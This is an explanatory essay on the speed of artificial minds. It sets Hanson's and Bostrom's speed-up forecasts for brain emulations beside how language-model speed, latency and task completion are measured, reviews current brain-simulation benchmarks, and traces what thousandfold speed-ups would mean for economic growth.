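# How fast artificial minds run: brain-emulation forecasts and language-model speed

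## What does it mean for a mind to run faster than a human?

The speed of an artificial mind is how fast it thinks compared with a person. Speed alone could matter a great deal, since a machine no cleverer than a good engineer but a thousand times faster would do forty years of work in about two weeks. Most of the early forecasts concerned computer copies of human brains. The economist Robin Hanson took roughly a thousand times human speed as typical for such copies, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in passages of *Superintelligence* reprinted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), considered ten thousand and a million times. The artificial minds people use in 2026 are language models, which work differently enough that applying the old numbers to them requires some care about what "faster" means.

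### Copied brains and language models

A whole brain emulation, or em, is a computer model of one particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) propose scanning the brain's structure, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware. They hypothesise that the builders would not need to understand how the brain produces intelligence if they had a complete enough record of its low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change state. In 2008 they called this "only a theoretical technology", and for human brains it still is.

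They also distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results by whatever means, while an emulation reproduces the chain of internal causes behind them. This distinction explains much of the difference between an em's speed and a language model's speed.

A language model is a neural network that reads and writes text in small units called tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word, though Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* notes that different models split text differently. The model normally processes its whole input first (the "prefill" phase) and then writes its output one token at a time ("decode"), with each new token depending on all the earlier ones.

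On its own, such a model only produces text. An agent is a language model that can also act. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal": the model requests an action, the software around it carries the action out, and the result goes back into the model's input for the next round, until a stopping condition ends the loop. An agent fixing a bug might ask to run the tests, receive an error message, write a change and ask for the tests again.

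Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, distinguished uploads from other digital minds before language models of this kind existed. An upload (another word for an em) replicates an existing human mind. Designers of other digital minds can use any algorithm that works, and the result may bear little or no resemblance to human psychology. Language models belong to the second group, even though they learn from human writing.

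### Speed-up factor and subjective time

The speed-up factor is the number of times faster than a human that a mind runs. Wall-clock time is time as an ordinary clock outside the system measures it. Subjective time is the amount of thinking or experience the mind gets through, stated as the time a human would need for it. One multiplication connects the three:

subjective time = speed-up factor × wall-clock time

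In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) measure the duration of an experience essentially as elapsed time multiplied by the mind's speed relative to a human's. At 1,000x, one day holds 1,000 days of thought, or about 2.7 years. At 1,000,000x, an eight-hour day holds eight million hours, or a little over 900 years.

| Speed-up factor | One second holds | One hour holds | Eight hours hold | One day holds |
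|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 10 seconds | 10 hours | 3.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000x | 17 minutes | 42 days | 11 months | 2.7 years |
| 10,000x | 2.8 hours | 1.1 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| 1,000,000x | 12 days | 114 years | 913 years | 2,700 years |

These years are made up of 24-hour days, whereas a full-time working year is around 2,000 hours. At 1,000x, a mind that never rested would fit 12 working years into one day, while one that spent as much of its time on sleep and leisure as a person does would fit in 2.7.

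Much smaller speedups would still add up. Sotala notes that a mind only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month on them every year.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky illustrate the idea with an upload that runs at 1,000 times human speed and watches the world through a video camera. While a dropped coffee mug falls, the upload finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails. A real mug takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table, which would give the upload nearly seven minutes of subjective time. The upload's speed doesn't change how fast the mug, or anything else outside the computer, moves.

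Subjective time in this sense depends on how fast a mind computes, which is different from how long something feels. People misjudge the hour, and a stimulant can make thoughts race. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think such a drug probably leaves the speed of the brain's basic computations about the same and just makes the mind switch thoughts more often. They consider an upload sentenced to four years in prison. If it ran at 1,000 times human speed, it would experience 4,000 years in four calendar years, while four subjective years would take about a day and a half.

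The phrase "a year of subjective time" is fairly literal for an em, at least if the em is conscious. For a language model, it means the amount of work that would take a person a year, whether or not the model experiences anything.

### Serial speed, throughput and latency

"Fast" can also refer to three different quantities, which a delivery business keeps apart quite naturally.

Serial speed is how fast one chain of thought advances when each step needs the result of the last. It is like the pace of a courier who has ten stops to make and learns each address only from the person at the previous one. At 20 minutes a stop, the round takes 200 minutes. Going twice as fast would cut it to 100 minutes, but adding a second courier would not shorten it, because each address is unknown until the first courier reaches the stop before it.

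Suppose a haulage firm's 500 lorries together deliver 50,000 parcels a day. That is the firm's throughput, the total work done per unit of time by everything running at once. Doubling the fleet would double throughput without making any lorry faster.

Latency is the delay between a request and the response to it. If a customer orders a parcel at nine and receives it at three, the latency is six hours. Most of that time may be spent in a queue at the depot. The firm might even lengthen the wait on purpose by holding each lorry until it is full, which increases throughput.

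Some mental tasks are like the courier's round. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at 10x speed would find it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. Bostrom and Shulman likewise list more copies and longer subjective duration as separate ways to increase the total amount of experience.

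A language model's serial speed is the rate at which it produces tokens within a single reply, since it must finish each token before it can write the next. The chip's clock speed is a poor guide to this rate. Ege Erdil argues in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) that no useful piece of the computation finishes in one clock cycle. He is answering the common argument that a processor running at a billion cycles per second must think vastly faster than a brain whose synapses fire 1 to 100 times per second. Each token requires a long series of operations, and a system that serves many users at once can produce an enormous number of tokens per second in total while each user's text advances at a modest pace.

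Published speed figures sometimes mix these quantities. Gaikwad (2026) complains in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* that systems and papers define "throughput", "latency" and "tokens per second" inconsistently. Suppose the first token of a reply arrives after two seconds and another 200 tokens follow over the next four seconds. Gaikwad's "time per output token" leaves out the initial wait and comes to 20 milliseconds, or 50 tokens per second. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis would divide all the tokens by the full six seconds and report about 33 tokens per second. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm adopted that rule on 3 November 2026, so its figures from before and after that date are not directly comparable.

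Latency is also complicated to measure, because many current models write out a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. Artificial Analysis therefore measures both the time to the first token of any kind and the time to the first token of the answer. The latter is usually what matters to someone waiting for a reply.

### Why an emulation has one speed-up factor and a language model has several

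Sandberg and Bostrom give a compact formal picture of what an emulation does. At each moment *t* the brain is in some state *x*(*t*), and a rule *f* takes that state and the current input *I* to the next state:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*))

An emulation follows the same rule *f* as the brain, so it passes through the same kind of sequence of states. Noise and chaos will make the two drift apart in detail, but the emulation's behaviour should stay within the range expected of the original person. If each step represents one millisecond of brain activity and the computer calculates it in one microsecond, the emulation runs at 1,000 times the brain's speed.

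The em does all its thinking 1,000 times faster than the person, because reading, daydreaming and long division all consist of the same steps. A proof that would take the original mathematician ten hours takes the em 36 seconds, including wrong turns. The em makes as many mistakes per thought as the person does and needs as many thoughts to recover from them. Dividing the human time by 1,000 therefore gives the wall-clock time for any of its thinking.

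A language model has no single speedup over a human, because no step in its operation corresponds to a millisecond, or a minute, of a person's thinking. The ratio depends enormously on what is compared. A reply in the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* compares a fast typist, at about one word per second, with a model that writes 50 tokens per second, and puts the model's advantage at roughly twentyfold (nearer fortyfold at three quarters of a word per token). For multiplying 32-bit numbers, the same reply puts the advantage of computers over people at ten billion times or more. Arithmetic speed is a poor measure of thinking speed, though, since by that measure a pocket calculator would think faster than a language model.

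Even in text, a model's tokens do not correspond to a person's thoughts. A model may write several pages of reasoning about something a person sees at a glance, then immediately write code that would take the same person an afternoon. *What will GPT 2030 look like*, a 2023 forecast of language models' abilities, proposes the phrase "sped-up worker" instead of "sped-up human" because a model's strengths and weaknesses differ from ours, which makes its speed at one task weak evidence of its speed at another.

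### From the single token to the finished task

What one can still do is compare finished work. The speed-up on a task is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, divided by the time the agent needs. The agent's time has several components:

time to finish = (tokens per attempt × time per token + waiting per attempt) × number of attempts

Some invented numbers show how they interact. Suppose a programming task takes a skilled person two hours, including ten minutes for a set of tests to run. An agent writes 100 tokens, or 75 words, per second, which is 75 times the pace of the fast typist. The job takes 60,000 tokens, so the agent finishes writing in ten minutes, and the speed-up on the task is 12x. If half of its attempts fail, it will need two on average, and the speed-up drops to 6x. (This assumes that something catches each failure immediately. A mistake that surfaces a week later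 adds much more time.) Each attempt also has to wait ten minutes for the tests, which brings the total to 40 minutes and the speed-up to 3x.

An em at 1,000x would avoid most of these losses, but waiting would take up a much larger share of its time. It would do the 110 minutes of thinking in under seven seconds and then wait ten minutes for the tests to run, for an overall speed-up of about 12x.

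Measurements of language models often cover only part of this chain. Artificial Analysis calculates its "time per task" by dividing the number of tokens a model uses per task by its output speed, which covers the first two components but leaves out the time that tools take to run. The firm also tracks how often requests fail on the server's side, but this doesn't measure how often answers are wrong. Gaikwad recommends stating whether a measurement covers the bare model, the service that users call, or the whole "compound system" of model, tools and control software. Only a measurement of the whole system gives the time to a finished task.

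The formula does not include the number of copies. A hundred copies of the invented agent, each working through its own list of such tasks, would complete as many tasks as 300 programmers, but each task would still take 40 minutes on average. To finish a single task sooner, the copies would have to work on independent parts of it or make several attempts at the same time, provided that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. In the example, making simultaneous attempts would cut the time to about 20 minutes, but no lower, however many copies were added.

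## How fast were brain emulations expected to run, and why?

Long before *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson guessed in *Lillipution Uploads* (1992) that an uploaded brain on a desktop computer might run many millions of times faster than a person. He gave no calculation for that guess, and he doubted that such speeds would suit much of the world's work. A mind that fast could hardly use a body. At ten million times human speed, the half second an arm takes to reach for a cup would feel like about two months. Hanson suggested that a million slower minds might often be worth more than one extremely fast one. He then worked out how fast an upload could think if its brain had to fit inside and control a body.

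### Tiny uploads with fast bodies

His answer was a person about a quarter of an inch tall. Small bodies move quickly: if a six-foot person shrank by a factor of 266 and kept the same materials, the time for a typical movement would shrink by about the same factor. The skull would shrink too, so the question becomes how much computing fits inside it. Hanson filled half the space with memory and half with processors. For both he used the specifications Eric Drexler had estimated for mechanical computers with parts on the scale of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The calculation runs roughly as follows:

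1. A brain model needs about 10¹⁵ bits of memory. At 40 cubic nanometres per bit, they take up 0.04 cubic millimetres.
2. An equal volume holds about 600 million processors. Each carries out a billion instructions per second, which makes a little over 6 × 10¹⁷ in total.
3. Running the model at human speed takes about 10¹⁵ instructions per second, so these processors can run it some 640 times faster.
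4. Memory and processors together fill 0.08 cubic millimetres. A skull of that size belongs to a person 6.8 millimetres tall, whose body moves 266 times faster than ours.

The mind would think 2.4 times faster than it needed to in order to keep up with its body.

The figures for the brain's memory and processing needs were guesses, and the published estimates Hanson listed differed enormously. With the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimates (a tenth of the memory and a hundredth of the processing), the same formula gives 6,400x in a 3-millimetre body. With the mathematician Jacob Schwartz's (a hundred times the memory and a thousand times the processing), it gives 64x in a 3-centimetre body. Hanson settled on "perhaps a few hundred times" and warned that he was much less sure of the speed than of the height.

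Heat was already a problem in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994). At full speed, the tiny brain would give off 56 watts, and Hanson remarked that such uploads "would glow like Tinkerbell". In his formula, heat rises with the square of the processors' speed, so halving that speed makes the brain think half as fast and give off a quarter of the heat. The paper describes uploads about 7 millimetres tall whose brains just keep pace with their bodies, running at around 260 times human speed and giving off 16 watts.

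The 1994 essay also argues that very fast hardware might not earn back its cost at first, because most of the first uploads' co-workers would be ordinary people, and the machines and processes they managed would suit human speeds. Higher speeds would become profitable once whole communities of uploads had adopted them.

### Bostrom's ten thousand and a million

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses much larger speedups. He defines a "speed superintelligence" as a mind that does what a human mind does, only much faster. His simplest example, quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds*, is a brain emulation on fast hardware. At 10,000x, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The thesis estimate is plausible, since four hours at that speed equal about four and a half years of unbroken thought. At 1,000,000x, the emulation could do about a millennium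 of work in a working day.

In Bostrom's version of the falling mug, a 10,000x mind watches a teacup drop "over the course of several hours", though 67 minutes would be closer. These cases illustrate what a large speed-up would mean, but they are not estimates of how fast ems would typically run. Hanson's book is the main source for those estimates.

### Why a millionfold speed-up looked possible

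*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a society of ems, and its chapter *Scales* contains the physical argument about their speed. The chapter compares neurons with electronic circuits at carrying signals and at working out when to send them.

Human nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second. Signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, or 150 million metres per second. That is a little over one million times the speed of the fastest fibres and 300 million times the speed of the slowest. Hanson takes this ratio as an estimate of an emulation's maximum speed-up if signal delays are the limit. Hardware half as wide as a brain would allow twice the speed-up, because every signal would have half as far to go.

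The lower end of that range seems safer. An em has to speed up all its fibres by the same factor, or its signals would arrive out of step, so the fibres that are already fast limit the overall speedup.

The comparison for computing starts from a neuron's reaction time, which is usually at least 20 milliseconds. The fastest circuit Hanson cites switches in 1.5 trillionths of a second, around ten billion times faster. Simulating a neuron takes more than one switch, so Hanson supposes that a parallel program could work out whether a neuron fires in 10,000 cycles of such a circuit. That would take 15 billionths of a second, and the em would run about a million times faster than a brain. He notes that quite complex parallel programs do run in 10,000 cycles, and concludes that speed-ups of at least a million times seem feasible if energy and cooling are cheap enough.

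This second estimate depends heavily on the choice of circuit. An ordinary processor runs at about four billion cycles per second, so 10,000 cycles take 2.5 microseconds (millionths of a second). The same reasoning then gives a speedup of about 8,000x.

### Why speed should cost in proportion

A human brain's 86 billion neurons all work at once, but each is slow by electronic standards, so one processor can simulate many neurons in turn. Suppose every processor handles 1,000 neurons and the em runs at human speed. With twice as many processors, each handles 500 neurons and the em runs twice as fast. The hardware costs twice as much per hour, but the em does twice as much thinking in that hour, so a subjective year costs the same at either speed.

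Hanson expects cost to stay nearly proportional to speed from about a millionth of human speed to about a million times human speed. He calls the upper end of this range the "top cheap" speed. Beyond it, dividing the work among more processors stops helping, because each processor already handles few neurons and spends most of its time waiting for messages from the others. The em can then speed up only if the circuits themselves do. That gets expensive because, under the 1992 heat formula, doubling the speed of the circuits quadruples their heat output. Each thought then takes twice as much energy, and the cooling system has to remove the extra heat from the same small space. Hanson allows that the top cheap speed could be lower than a million times human speed where energy and cooling are the tighter limits.

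### Why a thousand, if a million costs no more?

Within the range where an em's running cost is proportional to its speed, a day of thought costs the same at 1,000x as at 1,000,000x. Yet in *Variations*, another chapter of the book, Hanson puts the common speed of ems within a factor of four of 1,000x (250x to 4,000x). His reasons concern how ems talk to each other and how quickly their world changes, and have little to do with brain hardware.

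Distance is probably the most important. Two ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality as long as the signal delay between them is shorter than their reaction time. A person reacts in about 0.1 seconds, so an em running 1,000 times faster reacts in about 0.1 milliseconds. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, but the signal has to go there and back, so the two ems can be at most 15 kilometres apart.

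| Speed-up factor | Reaction time | Greatest distance for a meeting without noticeable delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 0.1 seconds | 15,000 km |
| 250x | 0.4 milliseconds | 60 km |
| 1,000x | 0.1 milliseconds | 15 km |
| 4,000x | 25 microseconds | 3.75 km |
| 10,000x | 10 microseconds | 1.5 km |
| 1,000,000x | 0.1 microseconds | 15 m |

Fifteen kilometres is about the radius of a large city, so ems slower than 1,000x could meet anyone in their city without moving their brains. A 1,000,000x em could chat easily only with others in the same building. In practice, these distances would be somewhat shorter, because light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum and cables rarely run straight.

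Hanson expects the em economy to double every few weeks, and says that ems slower than 1,000x would see their jobs change before their careers ended. A 40-year career takes about two weeks of calendar time at 1,000x, but nearly five months at 100x.

He expects ems to run at a range of speeds. Ems who work together would want to run at the same speed, so speeds would clump around a few standard values, each about eight times the one below. Ems would usually run faster at leisure than at work. The first ems would run near human speed, but ems would shift early on to the faster common speed. After that, typical speeds might slowly fall as cities grew and signals took longer to cross them.

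The 1,000x figure therefore depends partly on guesses about how large em cities would be and how much a short delay would bother their inhabitants. If the typical city had a radius of 150 kilometres, the distance argument would point to 100x. A programmer who speaks to colleagues twice a day could tolerate far more delay than a negotiator. Given these uncertainties, a factor of four looks like a narrow margin.

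### The slowest speed worth running

The same reasoning about cost gives a lower limit. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains how Hanson estimated it. A slow em needs less computing than a fast one, but about as much memory, because its whole mental state has to stay somewhere. The cost of running it for an hour is therefore roughly

cost = memory + (computing at human speed × speed-up factor)

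When computing makes up nearly all of the cost of running an em, halving its speed nearly halves the cost. Once computing and memory cost the same, halving the speed saves only a quarter, and slowing it further saves even less. Hanson took the speed at which the two costs are equal as the slowest that would make economic sense.

He used estimates of the brain's memory and computing capacity, along with current hardware prices, to place it between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. At the middle speed, an em that had been running since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year. The range covers eight orders of magnitude and depends on the assumption that the prices of memory and computing will keep falling at similar rates.

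### What the signal-speed argument leaves out

The ratio of signal speeds sets an upper bound of about a million times human speed for an em, but other parts of the machine could easily limit it to a much lower speed.

One difficulty is that Hanson's ratio applies to hardware no larger than a brain. If the machine is 30 metres across instead of 15 centimetres, its longest signals travel 200 times as far, and the limit drops from a little over a million times to about 6,000 times.

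Messages between chips are also slower than signals along a wire, because network hardware takes time to send and receive them. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of a network with as many neurons as a human brain, run on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. It reports that a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make one hop between nodes, the separate computers that make up the machine. If an em on this network advanced in steps of one simulated millisecond and its nodes had to exchange messages after every step, it could not run faster than about 930x, even if the calculations took no time.

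Good software can avoid part of this delay. Nerve signals also take time to arrive in a real brain, and in the *CerebroSim* model the average message isn't due until 76 steps after the neuron fires. The program sends such messages early, while other calculations are still running. Only messages due almost immediately impose the full delay, so placing closely connected neurons on the same node would help a lot.

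Heat makes the size problem worse. Hanson's 1992 post puts the brain's power use at about 25 watts. An em that used the same energy per thought would need 25 kilowatts at 1,000x and 25 megawatts at 1,000,000x. Twenty-five megawatts is enough to boil away nearly ten litres of water every second. To keep the signal paths short, a machine the size of a brain would have to shed all that heat. Spreading the machine out makes it easier to cool but lengthens the paths.

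Hanson's solution in *The Age of Em* is reversible hardware, which avoids erasing information and can in principle use much less energy than a brain does at the same speed. He also imagines cities in which cooling pipes take up about half the volume. The millionfold figure depends on reversible computers, which nobody has built on anything like this scale. A thousandfold speed-up would need much less cooling.

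Memory may be the tightest limit. A simulated neuron needs very little arithmetic, but each time it fires, the computer has to look up thousands of connections scattered across its memory. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) conclude in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that memory capacity and the links between chips now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing power does. They estimate that a simple real-time model of a mouse brain needs about 0.1 petaflops (10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second), which a single high-end graphics processor (GPU) can supply. The model also needs one to two terabytes of memory, but the largest GPU they cite holds 288 gigabytes, so storing the model would take four to seven of them.

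### How fast brain simulations run now

No one has emulated a human brain, but several groups have simulated networks with a comparable number of neurons. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), a model with 86 billion neurons takes 65 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity when its neurons fire seven times per second on average. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the slowdown reaches about 119x at higher firing rates, because each extra spike adds messages and memory traffic. They also describe a 68-billion-neuron model of the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement, which ran 578 times slower than real time on Japan's K computer. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) surveys earlier work, including a smaller but more densely connected network that ran about 2,500 times slower than real time on the same machine.

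The most detailed large simulation covers the cortex of a mouse. Researchers at the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo and their American partners ran it on the supercomputer Fugaku, using 145,728 of its 158,976 nodes for the full-scale run. The Allen Institute, one of those partners, says the model has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Anton Arkhipov of the institute told GeekWire that each model neuron consists of hundreds of interacting compartments, and that simulating one second of activity took at most 32 seconds.

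| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large network, K computer | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 82,944 nodes | about 2,500 times slower than real time | *Digital Twin Brain* |
| Human-scale cerebellum, K computer | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 82,944 nodes | 578 times slower | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Human-scale brain, GPU cluster | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 times slower | Zanichelli and colleagues |
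| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | up to 32 times slower | GeekWire |
| Human-scale brain, LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | not stated | Feng and colleagues |

Feng and colleagues report that the main part of their run took up to 49 minutes, but they don't report how much brain activity it covered, so the slow-down factor can't be calculated.

All of these simulations run slower than biological brains, whereas Hanson expected ems to run about 1,000 times faster. The gap is somewhat misleading because these groups have mostly used better hardware to simulate larger networks rather than to run simulations faster. *Digital Twin Brain* lists an early rat-scale model of 58 million neurons that took 65 seconds per simulated second at about seven spikes per second. The human-scale GPU model has the same slow-down at nearly the same firing rate,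 but it has almost 1,500 times as many neurons.

Smaller models run faster. *Digital Twin Brain* also lists cerebellum models of one million and one billion neurons that kept up with real time. BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg University, runs 512 artificial neurons about 1,000 times faster than biological ones, which matches Hanson's typical speed. It doesn't have to calculate each neuron's state step by step, because its circuits' voltages behave like those of nerve cells. A human brain would need about 170 million such chips, and the messages between them would also have to travel 1,000 times faster than nerve signals.

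Biological detail affects speed at least as much as size does. The human-scale models treat each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. The neurons in the mouse simulation have branches, and signals behave differently in different parts of them. A human brain has nearly 10,000 times as many neurons as the mouse model, so simulating one at the same level of detail on the same machine would run about 300,000 times slower than real time, if it fitted into memory. Nobody knows how much of this detail an em would need. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, and they consider the question still open.

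The LineShine brain simulation sustained 24.44 petaflops on 18,432 nodes with a combined peak of about 2,200 petaflops, so it used roughly 1% of the machine's arithmetic capacity. Messages between processes averaged only 357 bytes, and the network is efficient only with messages of several kilobytes. Speed estimates that divide a computer's peak arithmetic by the brain's needs, as Hanson's did in 1992, could be too high by a factor of 100 because of this low utilization alone.

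Hanson's rule that cost rises in proportion to speed holds up better, at least over part of the range. Feng and colleagues ran fixed models on increasing numbers of nodes. For a quarter of a brain, 16 times as many nodes gave about 14 times the speed. For half a brain, going from 2,304 to 9,216 nodes was almost as efficient, but doubling again to 18,432 added only about 50% more speed, because the calculations now finished before the communication running alongside them. Hanson expected this drop in efficiency at what he calls the "top cheap speed". Purpose-built hardware would presumably reach a higher speed than a general-purpose supercomputer before this happened.

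The estimate of the slowest useful speed fits current machines less well. In the human-scale GPU simulation, each chip's memory limited how many neurons it could hold, so running the model at half the speed would have needed just as many chips. On such hardware, memory becomes the main cost long before a mind slows to a ten-billionth of human speed. Hanson's slowest ems would need to keep most of their state on far cheaper storage, such as hard disks, and load it piece by piece.

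Feng and colleagues save memory with a method that would not work for an em. In one configuration, their program regenerates the synapses from a random seed whenever a neuron fires, instead of storing them. This reduced memory use to about 22% of the original in a test on a small part of the brain. The method works because the model draws its connections at random from statistical patterns and never changes them. An em of a particular person would have to store that person's actual synapses, which hold their memories, and update them as the em learned.

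Going from 65 times slower than real time to 1,000 times faster would take a 65,000-fold improvement. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing power has grown about threefold, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold, and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, a 65,000-fold gain would take about 20 years if processing is the bottleneck, 47 years if memory bandwidth is, and 66 years if bandwidth between chips is. Purpose-built chips could shorten these times considerably, and having to simulate more realistic neurons would lengthen them.

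## What was a thousandfold speed-up expected to do to history?

If hardware let ems run at 1,000 times human speed, each em could do 1,000 years of thinking in a calendar year. Some writers expected centuries of invention in such a year, or even in a few days. Hanson also expected very rapid change, but for reasons that had little to do with how fast ems think.

### Centuries of work in a day

The simplest forecast assumes that progress takes as long as the thinking behind it. The Industrial Revolution began about 250 years ago. If thinking had been the only limit on progress since then, a society running at 1,000x could have made the same progress in three months, and one running at 1,000,000x in a little over two hours.

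The best-known example is Bostrom's emulation that does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. But it is a single mind, so its day yields about 1,000 person-years of work, as much as a research institute with 1,000 staff does in a year. Bostrom also assumes the outside world keeps its usual pace. In the passage that *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes, a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human's has time to order a replacement for a falling teacup before it lands, but next-day delivery would take 27 years of that mind's time.

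Compressing a whole civilisation's history would take many fast minds. Carl Shulman, later Bostrom's co-author on digital minds, proposed such a scenario in a 2008 blog debate, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He asked Hanson to imagine studying the relevant research for a hundred years in eight hours, then splitting into a million copies running at 1,000 times human speed. He then asked whether such a team could really fail to build a superhuman AI within a month. The studying would require a speed-up of about 110,000 times, and the copies would put in 83 million person-years over the month.

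### What sets the doubling time in Hanson's economy

Hanson bases his forecast on past growth rates. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging. The farming economy doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15. Each transition made growth 60 to 250 times faster. Hanson says another such jump would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month, though dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Both ranges rest on only two past transitions, which are weak evidence for the size of a third.

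Hanson argues in *Brain emulation economies* (2015) that ems would cause the jump by ending a shortage of trained workers. If a workshop has ten machines and ten operators, ten more machines add little without people to run them, and new operators take decades to raise and train. Because today's economy keeps running into this shortage, growth has to wait for better technology. With ems, a factory that makes computers is also making workers, since each new computer can run a copy of an em who already knows the job. Machines and operators can then double together, and output doubles with them as long as land and raw materials hold out.

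The doubling time therefore depends mainly on how long factories take to produce their own mass in new equipment. *The Age of Em* estimates this from 3D printers, in a passage quoted by the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib (2016). Some printers can make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could copy itself in about a week. If it took ten times as long, copying would take about five weeks. Hanson settles on an estimate of one month.

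Faster thinking shortens only part of this process. Suppose a factory needs 30 days to copy itself, and three of those days go on design and decisions. Staff running at 1,000x would finish their part in about four minutes, but the factory would still need the other 27 days, even if the staff ran at 1,000,000x. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly has similarly argued that however fast people think, progress soon has to wait for slower processes. Hanson (1996) wrote in a mailing-list message that the slowest-improving cost tends to set the growth rate.

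Hanson also put the argument into a formal model. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard equation for output:

*Y* = *A* *L*ᵅ *K*ᵝ *M*ᵞ

Here *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital. The exponents show how strongly output responds to each input, and Hanson uses 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers. He assumes that technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years (a continuous fall of about 35% a year). While people do all the labour, annual growth is

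(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

That gives a doubling time of 16 years. Once machines can do any job, the supply of labour no longer depends on population growth, and its cost falls with the price of computers. Labour's 0.25 therefore joins the 0.02 for computers:

(1% + 0.27 × 35%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

The economy would then double every 18 months. The top of the fraction that gives the growth rate would grow because labour would get cheaper so quickly, and the bottom would shrink because the economy could reinvest its output in workers as well as in machines.

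The calculation doesn't include thinking speed. Adding it would change little, because an em running at 1,000 times human speed does the work of 1,000 ems at human speed and costs about as much as all of them. Hanson calls his assumptions conservative, and most are, but he also assumes that new capital is ready for use as soon as someone pays for it. In the model, reserving some jobs for humans lengthens the doubling time to 27 months.

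Fast ems might still invent better factories, but Hanson argues in *Researcher returns diminish* that useful innovation grows much more slowly than research effort. He says that where economists have measured the relationship, innovation seems to grow more like the square root of effort, so 1,000 times the effort would yield about 32 times the progress. He adds that most innovation comes from outside formal research. Builders and users make many small improvements that they can find only by building and using things.

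Caplan calls monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He expects zoning, regulation and shortages of key resources to slow growth long before it gets that fast, and says he would be amazed if ems even doubled today's growth rate. In their exchange on Econlib (2016), Hanson replies that sceptics could have said the same before farming or industry. Caplan answers that monthly doubling would require overcoming an accelerating series of obstacles, since faster change runs into more of them.

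The printer is weak evidence for a whole economy, which also has to copy its mines, power stations and chip factories. More recent estimates give slower growth, at least at first. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* expects physical growth to start after the growth in AI thinking and to lag behind it. It tentatively estimates that, with today's physical technology and abundant AI labour, self-replicating robots would initially double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots. It says doubling times of days or weeks might eventually be possible.

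Energy is another limit. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day. An economy running on such panels could not double their number in much less than ten days, however quickly its engineers thought.

### Eighty-three years per doubling

The two forecasts differ most clearly from the point of view of an emulated worker running at 1,000x human speed. If the economy doubles every month, the worker experiences about 83 years per doubling. Today's economy doubles every 15 years, so change would feel five or six times slower to the worker than it does to us.

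| The economy doubles every | At human speed, this feels like | At 100x | At 1,000x | At 1,000,000x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| week | 1 week | 1.9 years | 19 years | 19,000 years |
| month | 1 month | 8.3 years | 83 years | 83,000 years |
| year | 1 year | 100 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years |
| 18 months | 18 months | 150 years | 1,500 years | 1.5 million years |

At today's growth rate, the economy expands more than sixfold over a 40-year career. If the economy doubled every month, an em running at 1,000x would see it grow by about 40% over 40 subjective years. An ordinary human would see it grow 4,096-fold in a year. An em running at 180x would experience the same pace of growth as people do today.

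In Hanson's economy, which doubles every month, one calendar year brings as much growth as 180 years at today's rate. That figure stays close to 180 whether minds run at 1,000x or 1,000,000x, whereas it would be 1,000 or a million if progress sped up as much as thought. Much of the growth would come from building more of the same machines and running more copies of the same workers, so the year would bring less than 180 years' worth of new technology. If copying accounted for half the growth, it would bring about 90 years' worth.

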